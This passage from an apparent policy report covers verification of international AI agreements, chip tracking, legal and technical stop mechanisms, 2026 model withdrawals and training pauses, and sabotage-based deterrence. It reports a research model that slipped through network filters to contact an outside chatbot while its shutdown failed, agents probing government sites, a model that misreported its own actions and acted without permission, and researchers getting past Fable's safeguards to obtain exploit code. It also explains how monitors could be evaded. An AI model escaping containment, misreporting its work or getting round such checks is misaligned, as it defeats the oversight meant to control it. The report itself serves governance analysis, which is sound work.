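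This smuggling shows how poorly governments now track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median is estimated undetected smuggling.

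Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, American and Chinese auditors would follow new chips from the few plants that can make them to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". Investigators would trace older chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and the two countries would move those chips to whitesites too. American auditors would therefore need access to Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC, and Chinese auditors would need access to Intel's plants. Access to chip plants may be harder to negotiate than access to data centres, because the two countries compete in chipmaking.

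### Six layers of verification

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need evidence of what the chips do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification for rules on work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and they think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself.

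Security features built into the chips would give inspectors the fullest view. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, and some can protect data from the machine's owner. Inspectors could use these features to obtain signed records of the code and model a chip ran. Buyers already pay for some of this as ordinary cybersecurity, but states might have to replace chips with weak protection, which would be very expensive. A country that makes the chips could also build in a hidden flaw, and a country that owns them has plenty of time to take a few apart. Baker and colleagues think outsiders could not yet rely on these features against a determined state. They also want several parties to approve any use of the features to restrict a chip.

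Network taps copy the data that chips exchange. Chips working on the same training run must exchange data constantly, so inspectors could compare this traffic with the job the operator declared. Engineers could add taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip. The two countries would also have to vet each other's taps and build a small, secure cluster to analyse the recordings. A cheater might disguise one computation as another or send data over an untapped connection. Researchers still need a way to prove from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared job.

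The third layer uses sensors that measure physical quantities such as electricity use. Inspectors estimate how much computing a site did, rerun parts of the declared jobs to check that they are genuine, and check whether the declared jobs add up to the total. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs account for only 95% of them, 360,000 chip-hours are missing. At the chip speed the draft treaty assumes, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the treaty allows for any training run. Real training gets less out of each chip, so exceeding the limit would take two or three months of such gaps.

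An operator could create such a gap by claiming that its chips ran inefficiently, so inspectors need to know how much power an honestly reported job should draw. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can identify a job that a state is trying to disguise. Power sensors would be easy to fit to existing chips, but somebody has to design and manufacture suitable ones, along with server cases that reveal tampering.

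Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so governments could almost immediately set up a confidential channel and rewards for staff who report violations. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation. If 50 people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only 10 know, it is 18%. A state can lower these odds further by choosing loyal staff and punishing informers' families.

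Inspectors can also interview staff separately and look for contradictions in their answers. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective, because both have strong precedents and can reveal things that no sensor measures, such as how a developer trains its models or where a factory sent its chips. Interviews are cheap, but a small group can rehearse its answers. Better lie detectors might help one day, though a government could also use them against dissidents.

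National intelligence agencies are the last of the six layers. They already intercept communications, recruit agents and break into computers without asking permission. But an agency may refuse to share its evidence for fear of exposing its sources, and the state being spied on can't easily tell whether the spies are checking compliance or stealing technology. A state can defeat this layer with ordinary secrecy or by planting false information. Satellite images can supplement the six layers, but they may not reveal a small data centre inside an existing factory.

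Combining the layers helps a great deal if they fail independently. If each had only a 30% chance of catching a given violation, the chance that at least one of the six would catch it is 88%. But a project known only to a few loyal people would be hard for informers, interviewers and spies to discover. If those three layers always succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 76%. The technical layers can also share a weakness, such as a false list of the chips at a site.

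### Checking a data centre without learning its secrets

American companies won't let Chinese inspectors read their weights or their customers' messages, and Chinese companies would be just as reluctant. Inspectors don't need to read either if the operator first commits to a record it can't change later.

The commitment takes the form of a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work out the file from the hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that carries data between a cluster and the outside world, and having them compute hashes of everything that passes. A check would then work like this:

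1. The operator declares a job, such as answering customers' questions with a permitted model, while the taps store the hashes.
2. Some time later, the inspector picks a few of the records at random.
3. The operator sends the full data behind those records to a sealed facility, along with the model and the code.
4. Computers in the facility confirm that the data match the hashes, run the job again and compare the results.
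5. The inspector learns only whether everything matched.

The operator doesn't know in advance which records the inspector will choose, so it can't prepare honest data for those alone. If 300 of all the records are false and the facility reruns a random 1% of the total, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one false record. A training run disguised as customer service would normally need far more than 300 false records.

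When a job is rerun, AI chips can give slightly different results if they do the same sums in a different order, so honest operators would sometimes fail an exact comparison unless they used software that fixes the order. The facility must also be able to recognise forbidden work. Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool such partial checks as an unsolved problem.

The two countries also have to decide who supplies the computers in the sealed facility. If the inspectors supply them, the computers might send secrets out. If the operator supplies them, they might report a match that never happened. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* suggests tolerating very slow leaks, which makes the defences much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, stealing a model with 70 billion weights would take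 over three years. That limit protects weights much better than ideas, because a page of text describing a new training method would leak in about five seconds.

A cruder method is to limit communication between groups of chips, which doesn't require reading any code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Sending text answers to customers needs little bandwidth, but groups that train a model together have to exchange large updates. At 10 megabytes per second, one full update for a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than a day to send. Training methods that compress updates and exchange them less often can partly get around this limit.

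Plan A would combine slow connections, taps, rerun samples and regular wipes of the chips' memory, so that a hidden training run would lose whatever it had stored. None of these has to be perfect, because a state secretly training a model would have to get past every check, every day, for months. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied cheats who need to stay hidden. Such a cheat gives up if detection is likely enough and the consequences of being caught are severe enough, which is the deterrence condition again.

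### How many inspections are enough

Suppose a country has 200 declared data centres, one of them is cheating, and inspectors visit 20 at random each month. The chance of visiting the cheating site is 10% in any month. If inspectors always recognise cheating when they visit, the chance that they catch it within a year is:

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

They need ten months on average. At the current rate, the best models' time horizon would grow almost sevenfold in that time. A three-month training run would escape detection 73% of the time.

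Inspectors could use electricity sensors or rerun samples to decide where to look. In the last row of the table, monitoring has a 50% chance each month of flagging the cheating site and a 2% chance of flagging each honest site. The inspectors visit every flagged site, about four of which are honest, and choose sites at random for the rest of their 20 visits.

| Inspection plan | Caught within 1 month | Within 3 months | Within a year |
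|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random visits a month | 10% | 27% | 72% |
| 20 random visits, each recognising cheating half the time | 5% | 14% | 46% |
| 40 random visits a month | 20% | 49% | 93% |
| 20 visits a month, guided by monitoring | 54% | 90% | Over 99% |

Doubling the number of visits helps much less than moderately good monitoring. A fixed schedule would reach every site within ten months without sensors, but an operator whose site had just been visited would know that inspectors would not return for most of a year.

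AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human inspectors could check compliance without new technology. Under its proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, inspectors would work alongside the staff of AI laboratories and data centres, with access to digital records, research projects and hardware. An unapproved training run would then be very hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart agree that more access can often replace missing technology. However, foreign inspectors with this much access would learn many of the secrets that hashes and sealed facilities are meant to protect. It is hard to imagine two rival states accepting that now, though they might after a serious accident.

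### The chips that inspectors never find

Inspectors can't find an undeclared site by making random visits to declared ones. If a secret project had all of the 1.5% of existing chips that Plan A's inspectors would miss, everyone else together would have about 66 times as much compute (98.5 ÷ 1.5).

According to a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, the plan estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. An unaudited share of 1.5% would be a cautious figure if it also referred to the world's compute, but Astral Codex Ten describes the United States as confident that it can audit 98.5% of China's chips. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of its own chips, a figure American negotiators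 would find much harder to defend to Congress.

A 66-fold advantage also shrinks as algorithms improve. The table gives the time until the hidden chips could train a model that would have taken all the tracked chips at the start, assuming the secret project learns of every improvement. The draft treaty cites a threefold improvement a year.

| Share of chips hidden | Advantage of the tracked chips | Time if algorithms improve threefold a year | Time if they improve 1.5-fold a year |
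|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 66 times | 3.8 years | 10 years |
| 0.5% | 199 times | 4.8 years | 13 years |
| 0.1% | 999 times | 6.3 years | 17 years |

At the faster rate, finding 14 of every 15 hidden chips gains the inspectors only two and a half years. Slowing algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year gains them more than six years, even if they find no more chips. Plan A therefore depends more on controlling research than on counting chips. One of its defenders explains in the same discussion that the plan heavily limits algorithmic progress but lets permitted developers add compute because algorithms spread to secret projects and compute doesn't.

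New chips shorten these times too. If a secret project doubled its compute with chips from an undeclared factory, it would save about seven and a half months at the faster rate and 20 months at the slower one. Better ways of training over slow connections would let it spread its chips across many small sites, which are harder to find. But a hidden project has to do without some staff, electricity and ordinary technical support, and every attempt to get more could expose it. The table doesn't account for these handicaps.

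### What watching the chips misses

Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their scheme to large-scale compute to spare universities and small companies. This works only while dangerous models need thousands of chips. Better training methods could lower that number, and a researcher can work one out on paper and test it on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university's hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, no agreement of this kind can work, because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

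Automated research is a more immediate problem. AI systems that design their successors spend much of their time running rather than being trained, so a data centre could prove that it had trained no models in a given month even if its models had done a great deal of forbidden research. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, two companies that build monitoring tools suggest verifying that the model a developer uses for internal research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. Inspectors would still not know what the model was researching.

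Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible after a few years' work for models like those of 2024, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Inspectors would also have to check that a developer hadn't trained the refusal away.

People still have to interpret the instrument readings. A gap in a site's records could come from a faulty meter, a cooling failure or a secret training run. In the example of guided inspections, honest sites would set off about 48 false alarms a year. If a government treated each one as proof of cheating, it would soon destroy the agreement. There is also a risk that a government eager to preserve the agreement might explain away a real alarm. Officials can reduce both risks by deciding in advance what an operator must show to clear itself and how many days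 it has to do so.

Drawing on nuclear verification, Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* that negotiators should avoid planning for the worst case and expect definitions to be tedious and critical. An AI agreement would have to define "AI chip", "training run" and "new model" precisely enough for an inspector to apply the terms even when a site's owner disagrees. Each definition would need regular revision, because a company can redesign a chip or training method to fall just outside it.

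### What engineers had built by late 2026

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that most verification methods would take years of research and development. The most promising exception was the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks or restricts its work. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Plan A allows about the same amount of time for its own inspection technology.

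By mid-2026, Amodo, a hardware company, was building a pilot system of network taps and reruns on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing had fitted monitoring to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster and was letting a government-funded team try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Both companies hope the technology will be adopted, so the team's results will be better evidence than the companies' own descriptions.

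A rack is much smaller than a frontier data centre, and the performance required is demanding. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets targets that include wiping the chips' memory every few minutes and rerunning enough outputs to keep hidden communication below 0.01% of capacity. Its author knew of no demonstration that met them. In an early test by Amodo, provably wiping one rack took about 24 hours.

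A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026). A shutdown is easy to verify because a data centre that is switched off uses almost no power. But it would cut off every hospital and business that uses the models running there. Better verification tools would let those data centres reopen for permitted work, making a pause less disruptive and perhaps easier for governments to accept.

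American, Chinese and British researchers have begun to work together on verifying compliance. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), discusses verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and concludes that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing. Panda wants the technical work done even while a political agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

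Amodo cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for such an exchange. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods of estimating blast size. A 1974 treaty capping the size of underground tests came into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on how to check compliance. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar experiment on a single rack of chips, with each team trying to hide a training run from the other's monitors.

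## Legal powers and technical devices that stop a project

Inspectors who find a forbidden training run achieve little unless somebody can stop it. Stopping it takes either a legal power that the developer obeys or a technical device that works even if the developer refuses. Both work better early in a project, while the developer still needs chips, buildings and electricity from suppliers.

### From chip purchase to recall

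| Stage | How someone can stop the project | What the stop misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | An export office refuses a licence, or the maker refuses to sell | Chips the developer already owns, rents or buys from smugglers |
| Data-centre licence | An authority withholds permission to build or to draw power | Work spread over existing sites |
| Permission to train | A regulator refuses a run above a set size | Runs that the developer splits up or hides |
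| Internal use | A regulator or the developer bars the finished model from the company's own work | Copies that thieves have already taken |
| Public release | A regulator blocks the launch, or the developer shelves the model | Whatever the developer does with the model internally |
| Recall | The developer cuts off access on its servers | Copies of the weights anywhere else |

Stopping a project earlier prevents more of the harm it could do, but officials have to decide on weaker evidence. An official who refuses to license a chip sale knows almost nothing about the model the buyer would have trained, while one who orders a recall can test the model first.

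An open model, whose developer publishes the weights, can only be stopped before publication. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is a one-terabyte file, which takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. A website can delete its own copy but not the copies that others have downloaded. Testers therefore have to finish before publication, and they need to check what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

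Chip controls help only a little after that, because the weights of such a model fit in the memory of 13 H100 chips, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 without inspection.

### Licences, stop orders, damages and injunctions

Under prior licensing, a developer needs an authority's approval before taking a step. In June, Amodei proposed something close to this for public releases, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

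Licensing delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. At the current rate of progress, a two-month review would leave customers with models whose time horizon was about a third shorter than that of the company's newest internal models. Amodei nonetheless thinks governments may need stronger measures if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

An emergency stop order lets an official halt a project when a danger appears, without requiring the developer to get permission in advance. This burdens careful developers less than requiring permission would, but it depends more on officials noticing the danger in time. Liability for damage can stop a project only indirectly, because the prospect of a large payment may persuade the company to halt it.

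Private groups can also seek an injunction, a court order to stop an activity. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

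Those laws let a court forbid a practice, which is useful when money could not repair the harm. But private plaintiffs must normally show that the practice has already cost them money or property, which a future catastrophe has not done. A judge would also have to define which development to stop and then supervise the ban. Even a complete victory would leave Chinese developers free to continue. The suit seems more likely to uncover evidence than to stop development, because plaintiffs who survive the early motions can demand internal documents and question executives under oath.

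Companies can also be sued for holding back. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions an antitrust suit that Amodei's call for a slowdown had helped trigger by late September.

### Who holds these powers in late 2026

The European Commission has the broadest explicit power. Since August 2026 it has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European law also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations, but they can continue without permission.

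In the United States, no federal agency has explicit statutory power to block a model because it is unsafe. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can go to court over violations of the laws they enforce. Local authorities can refuse to let a company build a data centre, but they usually do so because of its effect on neighbours, water or the electricity supply.

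In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. The 2023 regulation exempts models that companies develop but don't offer to the Chinese public, but the government can act without a specific rule. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's enormous share sale two days before trading was due to begin.

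None of the three has a clear written rule that lets an official stop a dangerous training run or a company's internal use of a model. This gap is serious because the break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone within hours. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the order gave no details of the security concern.

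The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the vulnerabilities minor.

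Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order did little to limit attackers, who could have used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 instead. But Anthropic tested only whether other models could match what the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable. A more determined attacker might have got more out of Fable with the same trick, and officials had to decide before anyone had checked.

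On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

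The order interrupted a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Bove adds that the company's planned share sale faced the risk of another shutdown. The restriction on foreign nationals also covered Anthropic's own employees, and Rozenshtein points out that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The legal basis was weak. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters to firms exporting chip technology to China, according to the legal publication Just Security, but Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes using one to control access to an AI model as unprecedented.

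Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a customer who sends a question to a model on an American server receives an export. The customer gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department might reply that rivals can train their own models on the answers to copy some of the original's abilities. However, under its rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

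Commerce also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, but its order covered foreign nationals from every country. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The same export rules exempt software that its maker has distributed widely, so they would be even less effective against published weights.

Anthropic complied but objected that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new models. Both sides had reason to want a better process. A law could require the government to give the developer its evidence along with the order, have an independent laboratory test the model within days, and apply the same limit to every model with the same ability.

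### Four stops that companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic made the other major stops of 2026 themselves.

| Stop | Evidence | Speed | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Some restrictions began immediately after the attack, and the company announced the training pause four weeks later | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and a hold on its largest planned run |
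| Anthropic's partial training pause | Two incidents reported in late July | The company disclosed the pause about a month later | Several weeks of training on unreleased models |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's escape from a restricted environment on 20 September | Staff stopped the run after nearly three hours, and the company announced a wider pause five days later | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and a fresh start for the model involved |
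| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal alignment tests | Days or weeks before the planned launch | A model that was better than its predecessors at long tasks and writing |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of what such a pause involves. The company moved its research jobs one by one into more isolated environments and kept many paused until they met the new standard. Its expanded monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. This continuing burden will probably exceed that of a two-week pause.

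In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business report, Sam Altman says OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training in August would delay later releases but not the next one. Investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, which makes the pause look more sincere. But 刘 also reports suspicion that a company could use safety as an excuse when a training run is going badly. Without an evaluator inside the company, outsiders can't easily tell whether safety is the real reason for a pause.

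Anthropic's case shows how little the public knew at the time. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed both companies' pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

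OpenAI's September pause followed a failure of its shutdown system. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff were expected to pause any activity they couldn't clear within 30 minutes, but neither the software nor the staff stopped this run in that time.

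OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company set this condition itself and would also judge when it had been met.

GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to release. OpenAI scrapped the launch, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained why in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission. OpenAI acted on ordinary test results rather than an emergency, which makes this the year's best example of a developer stopping a release before anyone was hurt. The commercial cost may have been modest, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Shelving a release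 leaves the weights on the company's servers, where staff can still use them unless a separate rule forbids it.

### Devices in chips and data centres

A device can help when a developer ignores an order or nobody notices the danger in time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of technical and legal controls that would together prevent training above an agreed amount of compute. The table gives the paper's ratings, except in the last row.

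| Device | What it does | How ready it is | How hard it is to defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable licence in a chip's firmware | Stops or slows the chip after a set number of operations | Within a year, on existing chips | Easy for a well-funded cheat, who could tamper with the firmware or forge a licence |
| Limits on links between chips | Keep chips from working together as a large training cluster | Less than a year of research | Moderately hard, though some training methods get around them |
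| Tamper-proof compute cap | Blocks a run when it reaches its limit | Several years of research | Hard, though a cheat could split the run into smaller ones |
| Model locking | Encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can run them | One to five years of research | Hard with secure hardware, but doesn't stop misuse by the developer |
| Data-centre shutdown | Cuts off the power or the network | Available now | Hard if guards control the site, but useless against copies elsewhere |

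The renewable licence is the easiest of the chip devices to introduce. An authority signs a licence that lets one chip perform a fixed number of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts its operations, and stops or slows down when it reaches the limit. The operator must then request another licence, which could arrive on a physical device if the data centre has no internet connection. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can activate after purchase, and licences could use similar technology.

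The larger the licence, the longer a chip can keep running after the authority refuses to renew it. At the chip speed assumed in the draft treaty, a licence for 10²¹ operations lasts an H100 about 12 days. If 10,000 chips had all just renewed when the authority decided to refuse further licences, they could still perform 10²⁵ operations in total, enough to reach Europe's threshold for systemic risk. To stop them within a day, the authority would have to issue licences less than a tenth as large and renew them daily. Honest operators would then lose the use of their chips whenever a renewal was late.

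Limits on the links between chips are becoming less useful. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research at DeepMind in which developers trained models across distant groups of chips and got comparable performance with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. They recommend such limits only alongside a way to measure total compute.

FlexHEG processors that supervise the chips could track computation for a compute cap. Each processor would attach a receipt to the results it passed on, recording how much computation had gone into them. Adding up the receipts would give the total computation behind the finished weights, even if thousands of chips had shared the work. Someone who split one run into several to evade the cap would have to break the chain of receipts between them.

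Existing technology is enough to shut down a data centre. Staff can disconnect it from the network in minutes and then cut its power, but an outside utility can't shut it down alone because most large sites have backup generators. Training programs save their progress regularly, so a developer could resume the run elsewhere from a saved copy. The people carrying out a shutdown should therefore also secure the saved copies and keep them as evidence.

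### How a stop can fail

A stop order that comes after a model's weights have been copied is the hardest failure to repair. The Fable order came three days after the launch and still worked because the weights were on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have come far too late. Officials should treat a suspected theft like publication, because shutting down a stolen model may stop only the company's own defenders from using it.

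A stop can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. The June order targeted foreign nationals but also cut off Americans, because Anthropic had no way to separate them. Cutting power to a data centre where one job in twenty is forbidden would also stop the permitted jobs. Developers can prepare narrower stops. For example, when the new filter blocks a request to Fable, the user gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8. Hospitals and other essential users could keep a second model ready, preferably from another company.

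The more chips a switch controls, the more an attacker gains by seizing it. Someone who stole the key that signs chip licences could keep a forbidden cluster running, and someone who disabled the licensing authority could shut down compliant data centres when their licences ran out. Splitting the key among several holders protects against both. Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of losing its part to an attacker in a given year, and any three parts are enough to sign. If the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least three parts is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single holder. To block renewals, an attacker would also have to disable three of the five holders. But if all five bought their security hardware from the same supplier, one flaw in it could expose every part of the key.

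## Responding when a state refuses to stop

A government that rejects an agreement can ignore the authority that licenses its chips and post soldiers around its data centres. Other states then have to persuade, pressure or force it to stop. Mild pressure may work too slowly, and force could start a war that does as much harm as the AI project would have.

### The ladder of responses

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), members would begin with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could then disrupt the project. The table gives a fuller list of escalating steps, with rough estimates of their speed.

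| Response | Evidence it needs | How quickly it can work | How it can escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private demand for an explanation | An unexplained gap in a site's records | Days | The state hides the project better |
| Public exposure | Proof that other governments can check | Days to weeks | Leaders refuse to back down in public |
| Loss of the agreement's benefits | A formal finding, or a refusal to admit inspectors | Weeks | The state leaves the agreement |
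| Chip embargo | Enough to persuade the countries that make chips | Months to years | The state cuts off minerals or threatens Taiwan |
| Economic sanctions | Enough to persuade its main trading partners | Years | A wider trade war |
| Sabotage | Detailed knowledge of the site and its systems | Hours to weeks | The victim retaliates, or thinks a war has begun |
| Military force | Near-certainty about the project and its danger | Hours | War, possibly nuclear |

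A private demand has few downsides and lets an innocent state clear itself by inviting inspectors. The reply is also evidence. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a suspicious site is breaking the rules, and that guilty states refuse inspection 90% of the time and innocent ones 20%. A refusal then raises the chance of a violation to 44%, which is high enough to justify suspending some benefits but far too low to justify an attack.

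Public exposure works best when anyone can understand the evidence. In October 1962, American diplomats showed the United Nations Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. A photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are computing, so an accuser would need technical records or secret intelligence, which can be wrong. In February 2003, the United States told the council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. An accuser should therefore have to show its evidence to independent experts before it asks other states to act.

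Economic pressure is slow. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and the full agreement limiting that programme came only in 2015. An embargo also leaves a state with the chips it already has, and better algorithms would let it train stronger models on them.

A government that tried each response in turn might spend a year before it considered sabotage, which is too slow at the current pace of AI progress. Preparing economic measures in advance and applying several at once is safer. For example, a state that refused an inspection for ten days could automatically lose chip deliveries and access to other members' models.

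### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not they have an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The argument has four premises:

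1. States see a rival's bid for dominance as a threat to their survival.
2. They can detect the bid in time.
3. They can disrupt it.
4. Each state knows this and therefore holds back.

A state following MAIM disrupts a project before it succeeds, whereas under mutually assured destruction a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that sabotage can therefore deter even if the victim can't tell who did it. They want rivals to make the threat more stable by discussing which projects would provoke sabotage, starting with mild sabotage, and letting each other verify what they are doing.

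They also explain why a state might feel threatened enough to act. A country with sole access to superintelligence might develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Russia, for instance, would not trust an American promise to use the AI peacefully. If that country lost control of its AI, even its allies would be in danger.

Critics doubt that one country will get so far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that capabilities may advance without a sudden jump, that a rival could steal the model, and that nuclear forces could probably survive. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the premise as hype about military AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge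 in many small steps and unevenly across fields. On this view, a rival would not face a single moment when it had to strike or submit.

How states respond depends more on what their leaders believe about superintelligence than on whether those beliefs are true. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, but warn that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

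In September, Xi Jinping rejected a slowdown, which suggests that China's government does not yet feel this threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that strategic ideas can change quickly, and that mutually assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but leaders who change their minds late will have little time to make their threats clear.

### Can rivals see a bid for dominance in time?

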